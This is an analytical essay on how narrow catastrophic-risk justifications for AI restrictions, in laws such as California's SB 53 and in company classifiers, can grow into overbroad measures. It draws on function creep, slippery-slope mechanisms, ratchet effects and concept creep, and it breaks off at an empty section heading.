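# When narrow AI safety justifications expand into broad restrictions

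## Reasons, measures and the gap between them

AI companies and governments usually justify restrictions on the most capable AI systems by pointing to a possible catastrophe. A company stops its chatbot from answering some questions because the answers could help someone make a biological weapon, and a legislature places duties on AI developers for the same reason. But a restriction's effects can differ from its purpose. A filter built to stop weapon-makers may also stop nurses and students from getting answers.

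### The dangers usually named

Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, gives a typical list in its Advanced AI Framework, which urges governments to regulate four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the automation of research and development. The first two mainly concern people who misuse a model, such as a novice who gets expert help with a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers cannot direct or stop. The fourth risk is less direct. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that AI systems are automating the development of AI itself, which could amplify the other three. The company picked these four because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change.

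Legislators usually add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A cut-off of this kind is a compute threshold. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

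- given expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This limits the law to uplift, where a model helps someone cause harm in a way that other sources could not. The definition does not mention automated research.

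Other American lawmakers have largely copied this wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), has the same definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the same month, keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but adds cyber weapons to the first item and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available".

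### Who restricts AI, and by what means

The restrictions most users meet are set by companies. Developers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers falling under a restriction. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed certain cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests to a less capable model, as described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Passing on a flagged request in this way is called a fallback. Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, is not on any of the lists of catastrophes above. Anthropic's framework covers it under security, on the reasoning that a model with good safeguards stops being safe once somebody has copied it.

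Companies also decide who gets which version. Claude Mythos 5 launched alongside Fable 5 and is the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This is an early form of trusted access, in which a company gives fuller use of a model to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

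So far, legislatures have mostly imposed duties on developers and left them to decide what to block. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier version that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans and only required them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. So if a chatbot refuses a Californian student's biology question, the company chose to refuse it. Some legislators want to go much further. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI and a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator exists.

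Agencies work largely through licences. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

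### Stated reason, reach and overbreadth

A restriction's *stated reason* is the specific danger that someone publicly cites to justify it. Its *reach* is everything and everyone it affects in practice, intended or not. *Overbreadth* is reach beyond the cases the stated reason covers. *Under-inclusion* is the opposite fault, where the restriction misses cases that the stated reason covers.

An invented example shows all of these at once. A company announces that its chatbot will not help anyone work with one dangerous virus, V, and enforces the rule by blocking every question about viruses. The stated reason covers only V, but the block also stops a parent asking whether a child needs a second measles jab, a pupil with homework on how influenza copies itself, and a vaccine researcher who studies a harmless relative of V. All three are cases of overbreadth. The block is also under-inclusive,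 because someone who really is working on V can ask about laboratory equipment without mentioning a virus and get an answer. Blocking more questions about measles would not fix that.

American courts use "overbreadth" in a stricter sense than the plain one. They strike down a law restricting speech for overbreadth only if its excess is substantial relative to its legitimate uses. In the plain sense, a restriction is overbroad if it blocks even one harmless question, and calling it overbroad does not by itself imply blame.

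In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Schauer (1991) described a rule as a generalisation with a background justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive, yet some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and plenty of adults are not. If officials could ignore the age limit whenever it gave the wrong result, it would be a rule of thumb. A rule in the full sense binds even where following it defeats its purpose. Some overbreadth therefore comes with having rules, which is a good reason to withhold blame for it. The overbreadth tends to increase with the size of the category, so a rule covering "all viruses" will give the wrong result more often than one covering "V and its nearest relatives".

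Under-inclusion is just as easy to find in AI law. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the same attack falls outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model. The cyber-weapon wording in the federal bill would cover at least some of those cases. California's legislators also conceded in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

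Correcting a rule that covers too much takes less authority than correcting one that covers too little. In Schauer's example, a waiter who admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign is doing something fairly modest, while a waiter who stretches the sign to keep out bears and pigs claims more power than the sign gave him. Schauer cautions that this ranking assumes that wrongly using power is worse than wrongly failing to use it. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also makes it easier to narrow the law's coverage than to widen it. It requires the responsible official to set the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending so that they cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but it allows the official only to raise those thresholds. The official could therefore release a harmless developer from the law but could not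 use this power to bring in a dangerous one that the law had missed.

### Four explanations for a gap

Suppose an outsider notices that the company blocks all questions about viruses, though its announcement mentioned only V. This could have happened in four different ways, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The block may have grown over time. Perhaps the company first blocked only V, added V's relatives after an alarming news story, and was blocking all viruses two years later, without anyone going back to the announcement. When a measure gradually comes to serve purposes beyond its first one, it is usually called function creep. In that case, the original rule was fine and redrafting it would achieve nothing. The company needs to review the dated changes and ask whoever wants to keep each one to justify it again.

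Alternatively, the terms may have been vague from the start. If the announcement had said "dangerous virology" without naming V, the engineer building the filter could not have known which virology counted as dangerous, and blocking all of it would have been the safe choice. The solution in this case is to define the term. Real proposals have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a federal policy proposal whose provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term "severe risk", which nobody has defined.

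Small changes in wording can greatly change what a law covers. A discussion draft that preceded the federal bill left out the requirement that deaths or damage arise from a single incident, as noted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Under that draft, separate harms might together have counted as a catastrophe in law. The version introduced in July restored the requirement. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that drafters had narrowed their bill's definitions and added exemptions, including the one for publicly available information. But the drafters also broadened the bill by changing its threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

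A third possibility is that nobody can isolate the danger. The company may have defined precisely what it fears, but its classifier cannot reliably tell V from something similar but harmless. Or the knowledge itself may be dual-use, meaning that it is useful for both beneficial and harmful ends with no clear line between them, as when vaccine-makers and weapon-makers use the same laboratory method. A better definition would not help in either case. A better classifier might help if the classifier is the problem, though how often real classifiers err has to be measured. Giving access to virologists whose credentials the company has checked might also help. If neither option is available, the company has to choose between blocking harmless questions and letting some dangerous ones through, and it can openly defend a broad block on that ground. Outsiders will find this defence hard to test.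 The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities of models.

Finally, V may not be the real reason. Perhaps the company's lawyers fear lawsuits over bad medical advice, and the company cites a deadly virus because that sounds better in an announcement. This is pretext, a stated reason that isn't the actual motive. A more precise classifier would change little, because precision about V was never the company's goal. Somebody has to expose the actual motive so that people can judge it on its merits. Fear of bad medical advice could justify some limits on medical advice, but not on homework about influenza. Lawyers distinguish this problem from the previous one. In a discussion of laws that treat groups of people differently, SCOCAblog's *California’s rational basis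 has lost its bite* locates the real conflict in many modern cases in "lawmakers’ sincerity and choice of instrument", which are separate questions because a sincere lawmaker can still choose a clumsy instrument.

The pupil with the homework cannot tell the four situations apart, because the refusal is the same in each. One way to distinguish them is to imagine offering the company a free, perfect filter that blocks only what its announcement describes. The company should accept if technology was the obstacle or if the block had simply grown. A company with loose terms would be unable to specify what the filter should catch, and a company with a pretext would look for grounds to decline. The test is imperfect because real filters cost money, a cautious company may distrust a new one, and more than one explanation can apply. For example, a vaguely worded block can grow faster than a precise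 one, and a company with a hidden motive may be content with a bad classifier.

### Broad measures with broad reasons

A gap exists only when the stated reason is narrow and the measure is broad. If the company had announced that it could not safely judge any question about viruses and would therefore answer none, the same block would fit its stated reason. A critic could still call that reason foolish, but the dispute would then be about the reason itself.

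Whether the Sanders–Casar bill goes further than its justification depends on which reason its supporters rely on. Someone who believes that any machine more capable than people endangers everyone, whatever its use, has a reason as broad as the ban. But Casar also argued from a specific danger. Common Dreams quotes him objecting that the country relies on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, and urging Congress to ban "catastrophic AI uses like creating biological or nuclear weapons". The danger of biological weapons alone would be a narrow reason to pause all advanced development, since much of that development has nothing to do with biology.

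Supporters can also make a measure appear to fit its justification by falling back on a broader reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives a fairly exact purpose, which is to stop companies from getting round existing export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Judged against that purpose alone, requiring licences for physical chips going to Brazil looks too broad. The rule gives a separate reason for those licences, the risk that buyers will divert the chips, and this closes part of the gap. But the release also cites threats to national security in general, and hardly any export control could count as too broad when judged against a reason that wide.

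## How measures outgrow their first purpose

In the hypothetical case of virus V, a block on one virus became a block on all viruses without anyone revisiting the announcement. Real measures are seldom so easy to trace. Some expand so slowly that nobody can say when it happened, and others seem to have expanded but their text covered everything from the start.

### Creep and open extension

In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep", but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The proper activity is the job people accept the system as having. A change is transformative when it gives the system a different job rather than more of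 the same work. It is imperceptible when it looks like a small continuation, and contestable because people would have had something to argue about if they had noticed.

Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by whether the change is acknowledged. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and that the employer later uses to track attendance. This is an open extension if the employer announces the tracking as a new purpose and lets staff object. The same use is creep if staff first learn of it when gate records appear in a dispute about pay.

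Someone who alleges creep therefore claims both that the new function differs in kind from the old one and that nobody properly discussed the change. The second claim is often easier to check, since a vote, a consultation or a published amendment leaves a record. California's drafters lowered the casualty threshold in their AI bill by open amendment, so the change was not creep, whatever the merits of the lower figure. Koops wrote his definition for data-processing systems, which would include an AI company's classifiers, but both claims also make sense for a statute.

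### How one decision makes the next more likely

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh tried to replace the metaphor with an account of how one decision leads to another. He defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. This can happen even when A and B are easy to tell apart, because it depends on whether later voters, legislators and judges will actually stop at the line between them.

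He argues that slippery slopes would be rare if everybody had full information, unlimited time and fixed opinions, and liked each option less the further it lay from their favourite. A policy that was unpopular today would then stay unpopular after A. Many of his mechanisms depend on people not meeting at least one of these conditions.

The simplest mechanism works through cost. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Some residents want no cameras, some want cameras only if the police neither archive the tapes nor use face recognition, and most want cameras with both archiving and face recognition. In the last two groups, 30% of people would still vote no because of the expense.

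| What residents want | Share of residents | Vote for cameras | Vote for face recognition before cameras exist | Vote for face recognition once cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition and archiving | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Face recognition is voted down if the city considers it first but passes if the city has already bought cameras, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The people who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least. This can happen only if the first measure supplies something the second needs, such as equipment, information, experience or legal power, and if expense was what held enough people back. Lowering the expense would make no difference in a city that objected to face recognition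 on principle.

A related mechanism starts when people evade the first measure. In Volokh's hypothetical example, changing the law requires 55% support. A strictly enforced marijuana ban gets only 50%, but a weakly enforced one gets 60%. Once the weak ban is in place and people flout it, strict enforcement also gets 60%, because a fifth of voters think the ban slightly unwise but an unenforced law much worse. This "enforcement need" slope requires a swing group that likes the half-measure less than either extreme, so a compromise holds where most people are content with it.

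Laws can also change what people believe. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably infer from its illegality that it is dangerous, assuming that Congress consulted experts. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic, and he expects it to matter most when the subject is complex, a swing group has no strong feelings, voters are pragmatists and the public trusts the institution making the law. He describes these conditions as plausible conjectures, but he has experimental support for a related effect. When researchers asked people which of two cameras was the better deal, half chose the mid-level model over the cheap one. After the researchers added an expensive third model, people preferred the mid-level one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. A first restriction may similarly make the next look moderate, because an even stricter option is now under consideration.

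Swedish surveillance law expanded in steps, each relying on the one before. Markus Naarttijärvi traced them through government papers in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A law from the early 1970s allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year. Legislators called it a significant departure from normal safeguards. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered covering citizens as well and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 2007 the government widened preventive surveillance, citing the old deportation law as proof that the idea was not new. A 2012 law gave police access to stored communications records, including phone locations, to prevent or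 detect any crime that could bring two years in prison.

The government's use of the old law as a precedent fits Volokh's account, but it doesn't prove that the precedent changed anyone's mind. The attacks of 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London came between the two laws, and they might have led to the 2007 law even without the precedent. The limit also lasted for more than thirty years.

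Small changes can also accumulate because few people have time to resist them. Volokh's example is a ban on a rare type of rifle that hardly anyone owns. Most voters would not care, or would defer to the institutions they usually trust, and journalists have little interest in the sixth or seventh step of a series. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law makes this worse by ignoring minor intrusions, such as doorbell cameras. As people get used to being watched, the norms that courts rely on shift too. For small changes to accumulate this way, each step must be small enough to ignore, and either elite institutions or a committed minority must keep pushing in the same direction. Volokh acknowledges that a series of small changes may sometimes provoke more opposition than a single large one.

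Sweden also provides an example of what Naarttijärvi calls safeguard rollbacks. In 2008 the country's signals intelligence agency gained access to fibre-optic cables, and after a public outcry the government barred the police and security service from directing what the agency collected. They gained that power in 2013, on condition that they received nothing related to an ongoing criminal investigation. The government found this condition impractical and replaced it in 2019 with a limit on how investigators could use the information. The stated purpose hardly changed during those years, but technical amendments that few people would read loosened the protections around it.

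The remaining two mechanisms concern politics more than opinion. A measure can change the size or strength of the groups that will vote on the next one. Suppose half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban loses, with 47.5% support. If costly training requirements then reduce gun owners to 40% of voters, the ban wins with 53%, again without anyone changing their mind. A new agency can have a similar effect, since its staff and beneficiaries have a stake in its growth.

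Legislators rarely know how powerful a lobby is, so they treat its latest win or loss as evidence, which can give the winning side momentum. When the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer announced that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Momentum from one measure can help a broader one pass only if legislators were uncertain about the lobby's strength beforehand and the winning side wants to go further.

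Volokh shows that slippage is possible among people who behave in ordinary ways, but not how often it happens. Most of his electorates are invented, and he writes that his analysis "cries out for empirical research".

### Crises and the ratchet

Volokh's steps can occur in quiet times, whereas the economic historian Robert Higgs focused on emergencies in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that American government grew suddenly during the world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank when each crisis ended, but usually stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. He called this the ratchet effect. According to the publisher's summary from the Independent Institute, a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to government's growth.

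For the ratchet to expand government power, the public must want immediate action badly enough to accept less debate than usual. It also helps if the government can hide the cost, for instance by conscripting soldiers instead of paying what volunteers would demand. Higgs thought surviving agencies and legal precedents helped keep the new powers in place afterwards, but that the most important factor was a change in belief, because people who had lived under wider powers came to see them as normal.

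Economists have tested the ratchet theory on public spending, with mixed results. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American data from 1800 onwards and found apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression stood out clearly, and both coincided with a general acceleration in spending that the theory does not explain. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, studied Sweden and the United Kingdom from the early nineteenth century. They found some sign of a ratchet in Britain, mainly after 1945, but rejected it as a general cause of growth. *Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* offers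 more support, reporting that in OECD countries between 1975 and 1998 spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and only partly fell back in expansions. However, recessions are much milder than the emergencies Higgs had in mind.

Higgs replied in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network) that spending is the wrong measure, because the scope and power of government also grow and leave no convenient series of numbers. That is a fair point about legal powers, which can cost almost nothing. But it also means that spending studies can neither support nor refute the ratchet effect for legal powers. Testing it requires tracking particular powers during and after a crisis.

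### Powers that were broad from the start

Two of the best-known examples of anti-terrorism powers escaping their purpose turn out, on a reading of the texts, to be something else.

On 8 October 2008, as Iceland's banks were failing, the British government froze the UK assets of one of them, Landsbanki. JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008) put the amount at nearly $4 billion. The Treasury acted under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament had passed after the September 11 attacks. Ministers made the order at 10 a.m., it took effect ten minutes later, and Parliament received it at noon. According to the Government of Iceland (2009), the freeze also covered certain funds belonging to the Icelandic state.

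Nobody had accused Landsbanki of terrorism, and the Treasury could freeze its assets without doing so. HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) cites a belief that foreign persons had taken, or were likely to take, "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy". HM Treasury's explanatory memorandum (2008) gives the purpose as protecting British creditors, including many ordinary depositors, from an Icelandic plan to use the bank's assets for Icelandic savers alone. *Funding Terrorism* likewise summarises the statutory test as harm to the economy or a threat to the life or property of people in Britain. A commenter in Lib Dem Voice's *First they came for the Icelanders* pointed out at the time that this part of the Act never mentions terrorism.

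Parliament had put a general economic power into a statute with "Anti-terrorism" in its title. The text never limited that power to terrorism, so the Treasury did not stretch it when it froze Landsbanki's assets. Any fault lay in 2001, when legislators could have asked why an emergency response to terrorism included that power. Fastcase's *Britain Allowed To Freeze Billions In Assets To Combat Detriment To Economy* reports that Iceland continued to call the freeze "wrongful and unjustified" but dropped its plan to sue over Landsbanki in London. HM Treasury revoked the order in 2009.

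American delayed-notice warrants follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. Police who search a property under a warrant normally have to tell the owner. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in October 2001, lets a court delay that notice so agents can search without the suspect knowing. Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases* reports that law enforcement insisted it needed the power to fight terrorism.

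The courts have had to report on these warrants since fiscal year 2007. Drug offences accounted for 82% of applications for warrants and extensions in 2011, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The Guardian's *The majority of ‘Sneak & Peak’ searches were for drug-related offenses* (2021) puts drugs at over 75% of searches in 2011 and terrorism at less than 1%. Privacy SOS found 51 terrorism requests among more than 11,000 in a later annual report. By fiscal 2020, courts were issuing close to 20,000 of these warrants a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*. More than 70% were for drug cases, and authorities used them in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations.

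Section 213 covered every federal crime from the beginning, so those percentages are not evidence that its scope expanded. A critic quoted in Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* complained that the authority ran from weapons of mass destruction down to student loan cases. Drug crime is far more common than terrorism, so a power that covers both will mostly be used in drug investigations, and a low share of terrorism cases does not mean it is useless against terrorists. The number of warrants did grow. The Congressional Research Service notes that the legality of such searches had been uncertain before 2001, so the Act probably lowered the legal risk of a technique that investigators already wanted to use, which fits Volokh's first mechanism.

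In both cases, the law was already broader than its stated justification on the day it passed. Someone watching only for later expansion would have missed this, but comparing the law's text with the speeches would have revealed it immediately.

### Two restrictions that shrank

British councils' use of surveillance powers comes closer to real creep, though those powers were later reduced. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies. Its permitted grounds included preventing crime and disorder and protecting public health, although newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. Councils could use it, and in 2003 ministers also gave them access to some telephone and internet records. In 2008, officials from Poole Borough Council followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school.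 The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful because it lacked a proper purpose under the Act and was disproportionate.

Other councils had used the powers against littering and dog fouling by applying an existing broad legal ground, crime and disorder, to steadily pettier cases. No single authorisation was important enough to attract national attention until the Poole family's case. The coalition government that took office in 2010 had promised to restrict the powers, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 required councils to get a magistrate's approval from 1 November that year. An accompanying order stopped councils from using covert surveillance against dog fouling by limiting it to offences that carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

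American controls on encryption expanded further beyond their original purpose. Until the mid-1990s, the United States regulated encryption software as a munition to keep foreign governments and criminals from obtaining codes its intelligence agencies could not read. Companies could easily export only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys, so a browser maker would release a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. The rule therefore also affected ordinary foreigners who wanted to shop online safely. President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996. In January 2000, the department allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review.

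By then, pressure to relax the controls had built up from several sources. Foreign firms were selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone determined to have it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, which made it hard to defend the key lengths the government favoured for export. A majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill relaxing the rules. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the controls on source code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

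Volokh's political-power mechanism, working in the opposite direction from his gun example, helps explain the timing of both reversals. Online commerce had created a large industry that needed strong encryption and could lobby for it. The people threatened by the Poole case were numerous but unorganised, and they needed a scandal and a change of government. Neither reversal came from officials reviewing the measure and finding that it had outgrown its reason. The encryption rule also continued to weaken security after its reversal. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

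### The slippery-slope argument

People who oppose a narrow restriction because of what may follow are making an argument with several premises, each of which can fail separately:

1. The narrow measure, A, would bring some net benefit.
2. Adopting A would make a broader measure, B, more likely.
3. B would do serious harm.
4. No affordable safeguard, such as an expiry date or a constitutional limit, would keep A from leading to B.

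If the benefit of A is *g*, the harm of B is *h*, and A raises the probability of B from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then the argument against A succeeds when (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h* is greater than *g*. If B would be ten times as harmful as A is useful, the opponent has to show that A raises the chance of B by more than ten percentage points. B need not be inevitable, and *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* likewise argues that the transition from one step to the next need not even be highly likely.

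Most disputes are about the second premise, which people usually support with a list of past measures that expanded. Such a list is a biased sample because people forget the measures that stayed narrow. If governments adopt 200 narrow measures and 10 of them expand, a critic can fill a chapter with those 10, even though the rate is 5%. Even 5% would overstate the effect of A, because some places would have adopted B anyway. If 3% of comparable places adopt B without passing A, then A raises the chance of B by two percentage points, well short of the ten that the opponent needed.

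Volokh notes that gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. He also cites the health commission of Princeton, New Jersey, whose vice-chairwoman denied in 1993 that a measure about minors' access to cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. By 2000 the commission had banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, but attitudes to smoking might have hardened just as much if it had never regulated the machines. Volokh suggested studying cases where a slippery slope looked plausible but broader restrictions did not follow. The lists also have a problem that better sampling would not fix. They often include Landsbanki and the delayed-notice warrants, although neither law's legal reach had grown.

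*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* raises a philosophical objection. Slope arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones, which gives us a slope argument against ever using slope arguments. This is less of a problem for someone who names a mechanism and checks its conditions than for someone who relies on the metaphor alone, because readers can see whether those conditions, such as swing voters or cheap cameras, exist.

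Volokh disputes the older complaint that it is foolish to reject a sound decision today for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow. He answers that different people will draw the distinction, so a moderate who likes A cannot bind the majority that later votes on B. This is convincing, but rejecting A doesn't bind that majority either. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest measure can enrage a public that wants something done and so make the drastic one more likely. If Higgs is right about emergencies, a legislature that rejects a narrow rule now may pass a much broader one in the week after a disaster. Then *p*₀ is far from zero, which weakens the case against the narrow rule.

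### Which mechanisms could affect AI rules

The most plausible explanation is that a narrow measure makes later restrictions easier to add. A company that already runs a classifier on every request and has a fallback model for flagged ones can add a new category with much less effort than it took to build the system. Similarly, once a government requires developers to identify themselves and report on their largest models, a later licensing scheme would be easier to run, as gun registration makes confiscation easier. It is much less clear that effort or expense was ever the main thing stopping companies or legislators from going further. Anthropic's filter for distillation, which is not one of the catastrophes usually named, doesn't settle whether existing filters lead to new ones, because the company announced it together with the biology and cyber filters when it launched Claude Fable 5.

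The Commerce Department's chip rule of November 2026 is a closer match for enforcement need. It extended licensing to rented computing power because companies were evading the existing restrictions, and Volokh expects such a slope to proceed by closing loopholes. By Koops's test, however, the rule was an open extension and not function creep, since the department published the change and gave reasons for it. Calling it a slope in Volokh's sense would also require evidence that some people disliked the original chip controls and supported the extension only because they disliked evasion more.

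Some of the conditions for changed attitudes also hold for AI. The subject is complex, and a legislator with no settled view may well take another state's law as a guide. Illinois's use of California's definition of catastrophic risk is good evidence of imitation but not of slippage, because Illinois did not widen the definition. Tolerance of small changes could affect company policies more than statutes, because a company can revise its usage rules or adjust a filter without a vote. Testing this would require comparing dated versions of the rules and filters over several years.

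The evidence for political power and momentum is even thinner. Safety rules create work for auditors and compliance staff, who may come to favour more rules, but they also burden some of the richest companies in the world, and the encryption case suggests that a wealthy industry can get a restriction rolled back. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed their ban on superintelligent AI after California had passed its much narrower law. That order is consistent with momentum, but nothing in their public case depends on California's success, and Casar complained that existing safeguards are voluntary. The ratchet takes the longest to observe, because it shows only in which powers remain after an emergency ends, and California's law has been in force only since January 2026.

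## How definitions of safety and superintelligence widen

A measure can affect more people over time without anyone amending it, because its words and numbers come to cover more. "Safety" now includes harms that engineers used to leave to other fields. A bill to ban "superintelligence" defines the word so broadly that the ban may cover systems people already use. A legal threshold set at a fixed amount of computation affects more developers each year as computing gets cheaper.

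### Two directions of concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time, which he called concept creep. A word creeps vertically when it extends to milder cases, and horizontally when it extends to different kinds of case. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later crept vertically to include single or unintended acts and acts against equals, and horizontally to include aggression between adults at work, online abuse, and shunning, which excludes people without intimidating them.

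In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has moved in both directions since people began applying it to AI. Their baseline comes from safety science, the engineering discipline behind international standards for cars and electronic control systems. That field usually defines a system as safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The definition includes "unacceptable" because hardly any system is free of risk. "Health" mostly means freedom from bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

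The horizontal additions they discuss are systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice includes hiring software that disadvantages one race, and propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. The discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to consider when judging whether AI is safe. Existential risk is the danger that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future. The vertical addition is everyday mental and emotional wellbeing. Some researchers now want safety tests for language models to measure their effect on users' mental health. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", which can be psychological.

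The Act does not define psychological harm or set the point at which it becomes significant, so changes in ordinary usage can widen the law. If psychologists and judges gradually come to count milder distress as significant harm, the ban will cover more systems even though no legislator voted to extend it. California's SB 53 is harder to widen this way because its threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

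A company's own rules are even easier to stretch. Suppose a company lets its safety team block any request that raises "a safety concern". At first the team blocks only requests about weapons. A few years later, people who work on safety have come to see users' moods as a safety issue, and the team starts blocking requests for sad poems. The rule's wording hasn't changed, and nobody at the company explicitly decided to restrict poetry.

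Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and drawbacks of the widening without judging whether it is good or bad overall. Developers who consider more kinds of harm can see how one affects another. The broader meaning also encourages anyone writing a safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to specify which harms it covers. But people in the field now argue over what counts as safety, and companies can more easily pass off improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that the word becomes useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that keeping strictly to the engineering definition would miss real harms. They advise researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using.

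Fearnley and Habli's evidence shows more clearly that fields disagree than that one meaning gradually changed. Haslam followed words over decades, while Fearnley and Habli mostly compare a definition from safety engineering with recent statements by governments and AI researchers. They acknowledge that part of the difference comes from moving between contexts. Many of the people who worry about extinction may never have used the engineering definition. It is also debatable whether extinction is a new kind of harm, since safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. But Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is much further from anything in a standard for car electronics.

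### The dispute over the word "safety"

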